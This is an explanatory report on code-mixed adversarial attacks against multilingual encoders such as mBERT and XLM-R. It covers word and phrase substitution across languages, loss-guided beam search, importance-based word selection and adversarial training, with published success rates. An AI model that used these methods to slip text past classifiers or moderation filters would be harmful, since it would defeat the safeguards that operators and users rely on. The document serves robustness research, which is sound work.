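# Code-mixed adversarial examples and adversarial training for multilingual robustness

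## Code-mixing, multilingual classifiers and adversarial examples

Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages within one sentence. People who share more than one language do it in conversation, in text messages and on social media, so it will appear in the input of any program that processes their language. A multilingual classifier, a program that sorts text in many languages into categories, may classify an English sentence and its Hindi translation correctly but misclassify a sentence that mixes the two. Since about 2021, researchers have exploited this weakness by replacing chosen words in a sentence with equivalents from other languages until the classifier changes its answer, although the meaning should have stayed the same. The resulting sentence is called a code-mixed adversarial example. Researchers have also trained classifiers on such sentences, which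 makes them less vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### Mixed language as people write it

Papers differ in how they use "code-mixing" and "code-switching". *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021), which introduced two of the first code-mixed adversarial attacks, reserves "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests on mixed text, treats the two terms as synonyms, and *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) also notes that both are used for the same phenomenon. This report uses "code-mixing" for all mixing of languages within a sentence, whichever term the original paper used.

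Tan and Joty reprint some examples recorded by linguists. One mixes Spanish and English: *The man que vino ayer wants to buy un carro nuevo* ("The man who came yesterday wants to buy a new car"). *I am borrowing ya mixing?* (Bali, Sharma and colleagues, 2014), a study of Facebook posts, provides another: *the party workers [will] come with me without virodh*, where the Hindi word *virodh* means protest or objection. A third, from Suriname, mixes Sarnami, Sranan and Dutch: *dus gewoon calat jaiye, tab ego kerki links ki rechts* (directions to keep walking until a church appears on the left or right).

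In the Facebook sentence, English supplies the grammar and Hindi supplies one noun. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language and the language inserted into it the embedded language. The matrix language does not always have the most words. In the sentence about the car, the main clause is English, but six of the eleven words are Spanish. One common measure of mixing, the code-mixing index, is the share of words that are not in the matrix language. For the Facebook sentence, it is about one in eight.

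The matrix language also affects how well language models handle code-mixed text. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a review of 327 studies, reports that foreign words in an English context tend to lower a model's performance, whereas English words in another language often raise it.

Tan and Joty point out that most natural mixed sentences draw on two languages, because most people who mix languages are bilingual; the Surinamese sentence is an exception. Speakers also borrow whole phrases (*que vino ayer*, *un carro nuevo*) more often than isolated words. They often keep to one script, typing Hindi in Latin letters when the rest of the message is in English. This transliteration leads to irregular spelling, since there is often no standard way to write a language in a foreign alphabet. Bali and colleagues list both transliteration and irregular spelling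 among the things that make such posts hard to process. Five of the seven English–Hindi datasets that Khanuja and colleagues assembled have the Hindi in Latin letters.

Programs can also generate code-mixed sentences, but this synthetic code-mixing can differ from what people produce naturally. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) compares the two. Among learners who mixed Korean and English while practising speech with a language model, 96.2% of switches fell inside a sentence. When the researchers asked a GPT model and a Gemini model to play such learners, the shares were 49.0% and 68.1%, respectively. Giving the models a taxonomy of switches with examples raised these shares to 55.8% and 89.2%, but the models still differed from the learners in how often they switched overall and in their mix of purposes for switching.

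People notice when code-mixing is unnatural. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes a chatbot built to work through a map exercise with participants in mixed Spanish and English. Participants generally enjoyed the mixing when it was predictable. When the bot mixed at random or produced phrases that bilinguals do not use, such as *la fork*, they enjoyed the exercise less and completed it less successfully. A sentence can therefore be bad code-mixing even if each word is translated correctly.

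### Classifiers that learn a task in English

Much of the work on code-mixed adversaries concerns two models, mBERT and XLM-R. Both are encoders, which turn a text into lists of numbers from which a small final layer computes an answer. Google's mBERT has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, according to *Are Multilingual Models Effective in Code-Switching?* (2021). Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook trained XLM-R on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, as described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). It has a base version with 270 million parameters and a large version with 550 million.

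During this first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the remaining words. Both models train on a separate collection of text for each language, without dictionaries or pairs of translated sentences. However, XLM-R's designers made two choices relevant to code-mixing. They included some romanized text, such as half a gigabyte of Bengali in Latin letters alongside 8.4 gigabytes in Bengali script. They also dropped the language label that an earlier model had attached to its input, to help XLM-R handle code-switching.

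Researchers then attach the final layer and fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on examples of a particular task with the right answers supplied. These examples are usually in English. In 2019, researchers were surprised to find that a model fine-tuned this way also performs the task in languages for which it has seen no answers, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. The model then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had seen no labelled words in Devanagari, the Hindi script. The main alternative is translate-train, in which researchers machine-translate the English training examples sentence by sentence and fine-tune on the translations as well.

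The standard test of transfer is XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which covers fifteen languages. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one item, the premise "You don't have to stay there." entails the hypothesis "You can leave." The same premise would contradict the hypothesis "You must stay."

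To build the test, crowd workers wrote 7,500 new English pairs, and professional translators put them into the other fourteen languages. The translated pairs kept the English answers, which assumes that translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Mostly it does. Two bilingual annotators recovered the agreed English answer on 85% of a sample in English and on 83% of a separate sample in French. But in at least one case, a translator rendered "upright" in Chinese as "sitting upright", which turned an item in which somebody stands into a contradiction. Every attack that swaps words for their translations risks changing the correct answer in the same way.

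The accuracies below come from the 2019 XLM-R paper. All three models saw answers only in English; guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.1 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| XLM-R base | 85.8 | 80.7 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R large | 89.1 | 85.1 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 80.9 |

Every item behind these figures is in one language. The test's designers noted that their translations would allow an Arabic premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis, but they did not try it, and each sentence would still have been monolingual. A model could therefore score well in both English and Hindi without being able to combine the two. A premise and hypothesis in the same language also often share words, which gives a clue to the answer that code-mixing removes. Tan and Joty suspect that models rely on this clue. Khanuja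 and colleagues give a linguistic reason to doubt that monolingual scores carry over to mixed text. They consider a mixed language more than the union of two monolingual ones, since speakers use and distribute words differently when they mix.

Pires and colleagues tested how well monolingual training carries over to code-mixed text. They fine-tuned mBERT on separate Hindi and English sentences and had it label parts of speech in real Hindi–English text. With the Hindi words in Devanagari, its accuracy was 86.59%, compared with 90.56% after fine-tuning on mixed text. With the same words in Latin letters, as the writers had typed them, accuracy was 50.41%. Fine-tuning on mixed text in Latin letters raised that to 85.64%. In this case, mixing languages did little harm, but the change of script did a great deal. XNLI could not have exposed this weakness because its Hindi is in Devanagari. Labelling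 parts of speech is an easier task than inference, though. *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model* (2019) tested mBERT on reading comprehension after replacing some words with synonyms from another language, without looking for the most harmful replacements. Scores fell on every artificially mixed test set.

Little natural code-mixed text is labeled for testing models. The inference set in *GLUECoS* has 1,300 items in a single language pair, and collecting more for each new combination of languages is expensive. Programs that can mix sentences in any combination of languages are therefore appealing, as are methods for finding the mixed sentences on which a model fails.

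### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

The method comes from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They searched for changes that would cause errors and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes were much less effective. In one test with handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was wrong every time when the researchers used far smaller changes found by searching. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly define the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case".

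Changes to text can't be invisible, because a reader sees every substituted word. They must instead preserve meaning, so that the right answer for the original sentence is still right for the altered one. Tan and Joty's phrase-swapping attack, Bumblebee, produced one such example from the premise "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". XLM-R correctly classified the original pair as entailment. When Bumblebee put the end of the hypothesis into French (*We didn't know where les gens allaient*), XLM-R predicted neutral, though a reader of both languages would see no change in the relation.

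An attack needs a rule for which changes are allowed. The perturbation family, $S(x)$, is the set of all sentences that the rule allows for an original sentence $x$. For example, *Call Larisa Ivanovna* (Birshert and Artemova, 2021) attacked the language component of a travel assistant by changing *what are the flights from las vegas to ontario* to *what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario*. If the rule allows any word except the place names to be replaced with one German equivalent, six words can change and $S(x)$ has $2^6 = 64$ members, counting the original. If it allows fourteen embedded languages in the same sentence, $S(x)$ has $15^6$ members, more than eleven million. A larger family is more likely to contain a sentence that defeats the model, but it is also less practical to test in full.

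How an attacker searches for adversarial examples depends on their access to the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

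Papers on code-mixing do not apply these labels consistently. The attacks of Tan and Joty and of Birshert and Artemova both rely on the model's loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. Tan and Joty call this access black-box, while Birshert and Artemova call the same access grey-box. Anyone who knows the right answer can compute the usual loss from the probabilities that the model returns. NIST counts attacks that use such scores as black-box, and this report does the same. The assumption is still generous to the attacker, because someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether a substitution has brought the model closer to a mistake.

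### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training turns the attack into a teacher. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside the average. In a notation suited to sentences, their aim is

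$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

For each example drawn from the data $D$, the inner maximum, which is the attack, finds the permitted alteration $x'$ on which the model's loss is highest. The outer minimum, which is the training, chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible, with the right answer $y$ unchanged. Keeping $y$ fixed is correct only if no alteration in $S(x)$ changes the right answer. If a bad translation does change it, the procedure trains the model to give a wrong answer.

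The formula is attractive because, when the inner maximum is small, no permissible change can fool the model on that example. In practice nobody computes the maximum exactly. For images, Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following the slope of the loss in small steps. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. There are no small steps between two words, so an attack on text has to try candidates and run the model again for each one. NIST lists this extra computation among the drawbacks of adversarial training, along with a usual loss of clean accuracy, i.e. accuracy on unaltered inputs.

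The other limit is that the formula guarantees nothing about inputs outside $S(x)$. Tan and Joty propose that accuracy on code-mixed adversaries could serve as a lower bound for accuracy on real mixed text, and that a model robust to the first can reasonably be expected to improve on the second. The bound would follow if the sentences people write were members of $S(x)$ and the search always found the worst one. But bilingual writers transliterate, misspell, choose their own phrasing and follow habits about where to switch. Swapping words for translations reproduces little of this, and it also generates sentences in five languages and three scripts that nobody would write. Tan and Joty concede that their method does not fully model real code-mixing. Birshert and Artemova, whose training method also raised accuracy under attack, describe its benefit on real mixed text as "only a hypothesis",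 since they had no such text for their task. A model can become robust to $S(x)$ without getting better at the mixed language people write, so experiments have to test whether the models trained so far have done both.

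## Attacks that search for the most damaging mix of languages

Tan and Joty wrote two programs that look for the worst sentence in a code-mixed perturbation family. PolyGloss replaces single words, while Bumblebee, which produced the French example above, replaces phrases. Both start from an English sentence $x$ with right answer $y$ and look for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c \in S(x)} L(y, M(x_c))$$

Here $M(x_c)$ is the model's output for a candidate sentence $x_c$, and $L$ is the loss. The expression is the inner maximum from adversarial training, with the model's parameters held fixed. Neither program computes it exactly. They build their lists of permitted replacements differently but choose from them in the same way.

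### Dictionary words and aligned phrases

PolyGloss looks up each English word in a set of bilingual dictionaries. Many words have several senses, so some of the listed translations may not fit the sentence. For "bank", an English–Spanish dictionary may list both *banco* (for money) and *orilla* (of a river). PolyGloss therefore keeps only the entries that occur in a Spanish translation of the whole sentence. If the translation contains *banco* but not *orilla*, it discards *orilla*. XNLI supplies the translations this check needs for every item. For languages outside XNLI, Tan and Joty used machine translation.

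One sentence PolyGloss produced to attack XLM-R base was *He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family*, where *vardı yedi* is Turkish for "had seven" and *hermanas* is Spanish for "sisters".

The check discards many usable words along with the wrong ones. It leaves about one candidate per language for each English word, and none where the dictionary has no entry or its translation differs from the translator's. Tan and Joty also found no suitable dictionaries for Swahili and Urdu, two of the fifteen XNLI languages.

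Bumblebee takes its candidates directly from the translations, without using dictionaries. It first runs an aligner, a program that matches the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. It then extracts pairs of corresponding phrases from these matches and uses the foreign phrase in each pair as a candidate. In Tan and Joty's example, an English sentence with Indonesian and Chinese translations becomes *我不知道 what aku supposed to use it for*, where the Chinese means "I don't know" and the Indonesian *aku* means "I".

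Each phrase comes from a translation of the sentence under attack, so it usually has the right sense. Bumblebee also finds more candidates than PolyGloss, and its phrases look more like the ones bilingual speakers borrow. But the aligner is slow and makes mistakes. It often matched "the" with 的, a Chinese particle that marks possession. A further rule bars replacements that would disrupt the word order inside a phrase. Both programs normally leave foreign words in their own script.

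### Searching from left to right

Once they have the candidates, both programs go through the sentence position by position. At each position they try every candidate, run the model on each resulting sentence and keep only the sentences with the highest loss. This method is called beam search, and the number of sentences kept is the beam width. Tan and Joty set the width to one in their main experiments, keeping a single sentence at each position.

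Suppose the premise is "The dog is asleep in the garden" and the hypothesis is "The dog sleeps outside". The right answer is entailment. To keep the example short, the attacker changes only the hypothesis. It may translate each word into Spanish or German or leave it in English. All the losses in this table are invented.

| Position | English | Spanish | German | Sentence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
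| 1 | *The* 0.10 | *El* 0.15 | *Der* 0.12 | *El dog sleeps outside* |
| 2 | *dog* 0.15 | *perro* 0.40 | *Hund* 0.55 | *El Hund sleeps outside* |
| 3 | *sleeps* 0.55 | *duerme* 0.90 | *schläft* 0.70 | *El Hund duerme outside* |
| 4 | *outside* 0.90 | *fuera* 1.10 | *draußen* 1.60 | *El Hund duerme draußen* |

The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. In the example, $p$ falls from about 0.90 for the original sentence to about 0.20 for the last one. The two wrong answers then share about 0.80, so at least one of them has a probability of about 0.40 or more, and the model gets the item wrong. This error is the combined effect of several replacements, each of which only had to make the right answer a little less likely.

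The search ran the model nine times: once on the original and twice at each of the four positions. Trying the whole family would have taken $3^4 = 81$ runs, but the shorter search can miss the most damaging sentence. If *Der perro duerme draußen* had a loss of 1.75, the search would have missed it because it dropped *Der* at the first position. With a beam width of two, the search would keep both *El* and *Der* after the first position and might find that sentence, but it could need up to twice as many runs.

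Tan and Joty give the number of model runs as $O(|B||C||\mathbb{L}||S|)$, where $|B|$ is the beam width, $|C|$ the number of candidates per language at one position, $|\mathbb{L}|$ the number of embedded languages and $|S|$ the length of the sentence. The example takes $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 4 = 8$ runs, plus one on the original. The number of runs grows linearly with sentence length, while the family grows exponentially. For twenty words and fourteen embedded languages, with one candidate each, the search needs about 280 runs to explore a family of $15^{20}$ sentences, more than $10^{23}$.

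This search is fast enough to attack a whole test set. On eight graphics processors, Bumblebee took 60 to 90 minutes to attack all 5,010 XNLI test items with every language available, and under ten minutes with one embedded language. PolyGloss took less than half an hour even with thirty-one languages, because it doesn't run an aligner. Attacks that don't mix languages can also use beam search. *BeamAttack* (2023) uses it to choose word substitutions from a classifier's output probabilities, but first calculates the importance of each word.

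### How much of the damage comes from the search

Tan and Joty tested XLM-R large, XLM-R base, mBERT and Unicoder, another multilingual encoder from 2019. All four had learned inference from English examples only. Bumblebee could alter both the premise and the hypothesis, using the fourteen other XNLI languages.

They also ran a control that picks replacements at random from the candidates, without querying the model, and averaged the scores over five runs. The control is at least as informative as the attack, because comparing it with unaltered text shows how much mixing alone lowers the scores, and comparing it with Bumblebee shows how much further the search lowers them.

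| Model | Unaltered | Random mixing | Bumblebee | Points lost to mixing | Further points lost to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 4.81 | 66.86 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 8.87 | 61.66 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 6.49 | 54.72 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 8.14 | 61.94 |

Tan and Joty's best-known figure is a success rate of 89.75% against XLM-R large. It follows from the first row:

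$$\frac{79.85 - 8.18}{79.85} \approx 0.8976$$

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. In Tan and Joty's account for general readers, this is the share of all examples that the model came to misclassify. It is actually the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. The drop itself is 71.67 percentage points.

On these figures, random mixing accounts for only 7% of the fall for XLM-R large and 13% for XLM-R base, and the search accounts for the rest. But the comparison understates the fall, because the "unaltered" column averages accuracy over all fifteen languages, while every attacked sentence began as English, the language in which the models do best.

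A fairer baseline is accuracy on English. XLM-R large scored 89.1 on English in the original XLM-R paper. *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (Rajaee and Monz, 2024) reports that XLM-R base scored 84.9 on English and 74.2 on average, almost identical to Tan and Joty's average. From these English scores, random mixing lowers accuracy by about 14 points for the large model and 20 for the base model, or 17% and 24% of the total fall. These are estimates because they combine results from separately fine-tuned copies of each model. Random mixing looks much more harmful by these estimates than it does in the table, but the search still accounts for most of the fall.

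Searching does more damage partly because it tries many mixes. If each random mix of an item were an independent draw with a 75% chance of a right answer, the model would answer all nine of nine draws correctly only about 7.5% of the time, slightly below the 8.18% accuracy that remained after Bumblebee's attack. Real draws are not independent, since a model that handles one mix of an easy sentence will probably handle the next, so an attacker needs more than nine. Bumblebee tries far more, and each step builds on the most damaging sentence so far.

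The 8.18% score applies to an attacker who can query the model many times and already knows the right answer. The 75.04% score is closer to what we would expect when a person writes one mixed sentence without trying to fool the model, although random replacement does not imitate how people mix languages. Tan and Joty stress the worst case and rightly warn that worst-case scores may be much lower than scores on test sets written by people. However, a model with a low worst-case score can still perform fairly well on most mixed sentences.

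These models are old, but newer ones still lose accuracy on mixed text even when no attack has searched for the most damaging mix. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports an average drop of about 11% on code-switched questions covering sixteen language pairs.

PolyGloss did less damage than Bumblebee when both had the same thirteen languages. It lowered XLM-R large's score from 81.10 to 28.28, whereas Bumblebee lowered it to 11.31. Without the check against translations, PolyGloss lowered the score to 6.06, but some of its replacements may then have had the wrong sense.

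Tan and Joty also used Bumblebee on question answering. In XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions with professional translations, a model must pick out the words in a paragraph that answer each question. F1 measures how much the chosen words overlap with the correct ones, and a perfect match scores 100. Bumblebee altered only the questions. The F1 score of XLM-R large fell from 75.64 to 35.32, that of XLM-R base from 68.90 to 17.95, and that of mBERT from 64.66 to 20.66. The share of answers that XLM-R large got exactly right fell from 61.39% to 22.52%.

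This task has no random control, so it is unknown how much of the damage is due to the search. The share may well be smaller than for inference. Rajaee and Monz gave XLM-R base the question in one language and the paragraph in another, with no search, and its average F1 fell from 72.0 to 36.8. When either the question or the paragraph was in English, the average was 58.1. Combining languages is evidently hard for these models when they have to locate an answer, even if the combination isn't chosen to cause errors.

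### More languages or a wider beam

An attacker with spare computing time can widen the beam or add another embedded language. Tripling either the beam width or the number of embedded languages triples the number of runs, according to the run-count formula. Tan and Joty compared the two options. They started with Swahili alone and a beam width of one, then either widened the beam or added French and Spanish. The table gives the attack success rates.

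| What increases | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width, with Swahili only | 48.52% | 48.95% | 49.67% |
| Number of languages, with beam width one | 48.52% | 69.09% | 75.73% |

Adding two languages raised the success rate by 27 points, while widening the beam from one sentence to three raised it by about one. A wider beam searches more of the same family, $S(x)$. An extra language enlarges that family and gives the attack more phrases to try at every position, including those where no Swahili phrase did much harm. The small gain from the wider beam suggests that carrying one sentence forward is usually good enough, though beams of two and three are still narrow and are weak evidence of what an exhaustive search would find.

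PolyGloss also became more effective with more languages. When Tan and Joty raised the number of languages from thirteen to thirty-one, XLM-R large's score under the attack fell from 28.28 to 8.76.

For the same reason, the results with fourteen embedded languages poorly predict how much damage an attacker who speaks two languages could do. Tan and Joty also ran Bumblebee on XLM-R base with English and one other language at a time. The table below shows some of the nineteen pairs, with the amount of text in the second language in XLM-R's pretraining data.

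| Embedded language | Accuracy after attack | Pretraining text (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 36.32 | 137.3 |
| Filipino | 36.96 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 38.54 | 1.6 |
| Urdu | 42.09 | 5.7 |
| Hindi | 48.62 | 20.2 |
| French | 49.00 | 56.8 |
| Afrikaans | 49.30 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 54.33 | 278.0 |
| German | 55.42 | 66.6 |
| Romanian | 56.26 | 61.4 |

Embedding a single language makes the model lose between a third and somewhat over half of its correct answers, compared with an English score of about 85. Vietnamese and Romanian are the two extremes among the nineteen languages. This loss is serious but much smaller than with fourteen embedded languages, when only 3.53% remains.

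Tan and Joty think that the amount of pretraining text generally matters more than the type of language. This fits the model's weakness in Filipino, Swahili and Urdu, which had little pretraining text, but not its results in Afrikaans and Vietnamese. Afrikaans had the least text of any language in the experiment, yet the model was still fairly robust to it, perhaps because there was so much text in related languages. Vietnamese was the most damaging language even though it had more text than German. Tan and Joty suggest that this is because Vietnamese uses Latin letters but shares few words with English and places adjectives differently.

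Relatedness also seems to matter for larger sets of languages. Under Bumblebee, XLM-R base scored 27.74% when the attack could use Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish. It scored 12.53% when the attack could use Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese, although the model had been trained on more than twice as much text in the second set as in the first.

The attacker does not need professional translations, either. For English and French, Tan and Joty replaced XNLI's translations with the output of a translation system trained without any translated sentence pairs. Accuracy under attack was 46.78%, slightly lower than the 49.00% with professional translations. The attack was no less effective, though worse translations are also more likely to change what a sentence means.

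### Words shared by premise and hypothesis

Models that handle each language fairly well can still fail when a sentence combines them. Tan and Joty blame the models' reliance on the clue mentioned earlier, the words that premise and hypothesis share. In their explanation, translating some of these words misleads a model that counts shared words instead of comparing meanings.

The idea comes from *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), in which K, Wang and colleagues trained versions of BERT on two languages each. One was "Fake-English", made by shifting every character of English text to a different code, so that it keeps English grammar and word frequencies but shares no characters with any other language. They then trained the models to do inference in Fake-English and tested them on XNLI. The model that had also seen Spanish scored 78.5 with both sentences in Fake-English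 and 70.9 with both in Spanish, but 57.9 with a Fake-English premise and a Spanish hypothesis. The corresponding model for Hindi fell to 45.7. K and colleagues suggested word matching as one possible explanation and left it for others to test.

Rajaee and Monz found a similar effect with real languages. XLM-R base averaged 74.2 when premise and hypothesis were in the same language and 64.8 when they were in different ones, which is close to the 65.19 that Tan and Joty got from random mixing. Rajaee and Monz also fine-tuned mBERT on inference examples in which they had shuffled the words of every sentence. This model averaged 63.8 on normal sentences, compared with 65.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. The small drop suggests that the model didn't depend much on grammar.

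Related evidence on word overlap comes from studies that don't mix languages. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested whether English inference models rely on overlap, using pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) found that translating the premise and the hypothesis separately can change how many words they share, which severely affects how well models generalize.

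One of the adversaries Tan and Joty published shows how the account might work. In the premise, a speaker says that "two or three aircraft arrive in a week". XLM-R correctly judged that the hypothesis, "There are never any aircraft arriving", contradicts this. Bumblebee changed the hypothesis to *从来没有 aircraft arriving*, where the Chinese means roughly "there have never been", and put the opening words of the premise into Russian and Swahili, leaving the part about the aircraft in English. XLM-R then predicted entailment. Tan and Joty argue that replacing a few words should not so badly affect a model that compares meanings.

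However, the example does not show what happens when overlap disappears, because the premise and hypothesis still share "aircraft", and "arrive" still resembles "arriving". The change removed the English word "never". A model that relies on matching words would have two matches and no English negation to count against them, so it would favour entailment. In the other published change from contradiction to entailment, Bumblebee also put the negation in another language.

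Removing overlap has the opposite effect. When Rajaee and Monz put premise and hypothesis in different languages, mBERT's accuracy fell from 61.3 to 22.3 on items whose correct answer was entailment and rose slightly, from 67.3 to 70.5, on the others. When the two sentences share few words, the model tends to predict that the hypothesis does not follow. This may help explain why models under attack switch away from entailment, but not why they would switch to it.

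In the aircraft example, the model may have used only the hypothesis, without comparing it to the premise. *AmericasNLI* (2021) cites earlier work showing that flaws in the English training data let models classify examples this way. If "never" in a hypothesis is by itself a cue for contradiction, translating it would remove the cue whatever the premise contains. One example cannot show whether the model relied on this cue or compared the two sentences.

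Low word overlap is also only part of the reason models do worse when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages. Rajaee and Monz also tested InfoXLM, whose pretraining included translated sentence pairs. Its average score fell by only 5 points, from 75.4 to 70.3, even though the premise and hypothesis shared as few words as they did for XLM-R base. A model that has learned which words are translations of each other can match them across languages, so the missing overlap matters less. Poor links between languages seem to contribute to the weakness as much as reliance on shared words does.

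The size of the effect is also hard to explain by word overlap. Putting the premise and hypothesis in different languages removes most of their shared words and lowers XLM-R base's accuracy by about ten points, while Bumblebee lowers it by seventy. Overlap could account for a fall that large only if the search exploits it selectively, replacing shared words when the right answer is entailment, and keeping them but replacing the negation when the right answer is contradiction. A search guided by the loss could well do both, since it uses the right answer for each item. Breaking down Bumblebee's successes by the right answer would be a simple check, but Tan and Joty report only overall accuracy.

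## Attacks that change the most important words or go word by word

Other attacks need fewer runs of the model than Bumblebee because they embed one language at a time, change only the words that most affect the prediction, or choose their changes without running the model. They also cover tasks that Tan and Joty did not try, such as interpreting travel requests and classifying emotion, sentiment and abuse.

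### One word at a time, in random order

Birshert and Artemova attacked models that turn a travel request into instructions for a booking program. Such a model assigns the sentence an intent, such as finding a flight, and labels the words that fill slots, such as the departure and arrival cities and the date. The requests come from MultiAtis++, which has 4,978 training sentences and 893 test sentences in each of seven languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Birshert and Artemova fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on all seven languages, and separate copies on English alone.

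The attack embeds one language in the sentence and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the model's loss on the original sentence.
2. Put the word positions in random order.
3. At each position, replace the word with its equivalent in the embedded language and run the model again.
4. Keep the replacement if the loss is at least as high as before. Otherwise restore the old word.

A nine-word request with one candidate per word takes ten runs. Bumblebee works similarly when it uses one embedded language and a beam width of one, but it goes through the words from left to right.

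The word-level attack gets its equivalents from M2M-100, a translation model that translates each word in isolation. The phrase-level attack, like Bumblebee, gets them by running an aligner on the dataset's own translations. It turned *please find flights available from kansas city to newark* into *encontre find flights disponíveis from kansas city para newark*. Here *disponíveis* is Portuguese for "available" and *para* for "to". But the aligner wrongly matched *encontre*, which means "find", with *please*, so the request now contains "find" in both languages.

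A replacement can be longer than the original word, which matters because every word needs a slot label. In the dataset's labelling scheme, B marks the first word of a slot, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any slot. The attack therefore extends the label over all the new words. In this invented example, it replaces "nonstop" with the Spanish *sin escalas*:

| Request | Labels |
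|---|---|
| *nonstop flights to newark* | B-stops, O, O, B-arrival |
| *sin escalas flights to newark* | B-stops, I-stops, O, O, B-arrival |

The model now has to get two labels right to recover the same piece of information.

Birshert and Artemova scored the intents, the slots and the share of sentences in which the model got everything right:

| Training languages | Measure | Before attack | Phrase-level | Word-level |
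|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Intent accuracy | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| All seven | Slot F1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All seven | Whole sentence correct | 83% | 35% | 14% |
| English only | Intent accuracy | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| English only | Slot F1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| English only | Whole sentence correct | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Whole-sentence accuracy falls furthest because one wrong slot makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a request had five slot labels and the model got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right 77% of the time. At 60% per label, that would fall to 8%. Real errors are not independent and F1 is not a probability, but the calculation gives roughly the pattern in the table.

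The intent is easier to recover than the slots because several words usually indicate it. In the Newark request, "flights" is almost enough to identify the intent, and the attack left that word in English. A slot can depend on a single short word. Only "to" marks Newark as the arrival city, and the attack changed it to *para*. The loss may also steer the attack towards slots, because each sentence has one intent label but a slot label for every word.

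Training on all seven languages helped, but the phrase-level attack still made those models fail on more than half of the sentences they had gotten right. They had learned the task in both English and Portuguese, but never from sentences that mixed the two. A lack of task examples in the embedded language therefore can't fully explain the weakness, though it could have for Tan and Joty's models, which learned inference from English alone.

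Birshert and Artemova's word-level attack did more damage than their phrase-level one, whereas Tan and Joty found their phrase attack stronger. The difference may arise because Birshert and Artemova's word-level attack does not check replacements against a translation of the whole sentence, as PolyGloss does. Some of its extra damage may therefore come from words translated in the wrong sense, and for this reason they describe its results as a rough lower bound. Like Tan and Joty, they found that models coped better when the two languages were closely related. However, they did not test random replacements, so their results do not separate the effect of choosing harmful words from the effect of mixing languages.

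### Translating the words that matter most

Trying a translation at every position wastes model runs on words that hardly affect the prediction. Most black-box attacks on text therefore rank words by their influence on the prediction and start with the most influential, as *Explain2Attack* (2020) explains. *IndoRobusta* (Adilazuarda, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to Indonesian sentences with an attack called IndoRobusta-Blend, which inserts words from English, Javanese, Sundanese or Malay.

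To measure a word's influence, the attack hides the word behind a mask and runs the model again. Let $f(Y|X)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer $Y$ for the sentence $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the sentence with word $w$ masked. If the model still answers $Y$, the importance of $w$ is the fall in that probability:

$$I_w = f(Y|X) - f(Y|X_{\setminus w})$$

If masking the word changes the answer to a wrong one, $\bar{Y}$, the rise in the probability of $\bar{Y}$ counts as well:

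$$I_w = \left[f(Y|X) - f(Y|X_{\setminus w})\right] + \left[f(\bar{Y}|X_{\setminus w}) - f(\bar{Y}|X)\right]$$

Suppose a model has to classify the positive review *pelayanan ramah dan makanan enak* ("friendly service and tasty food"). The probabilities below are invented, and the rest goes to a third label, "neutral".

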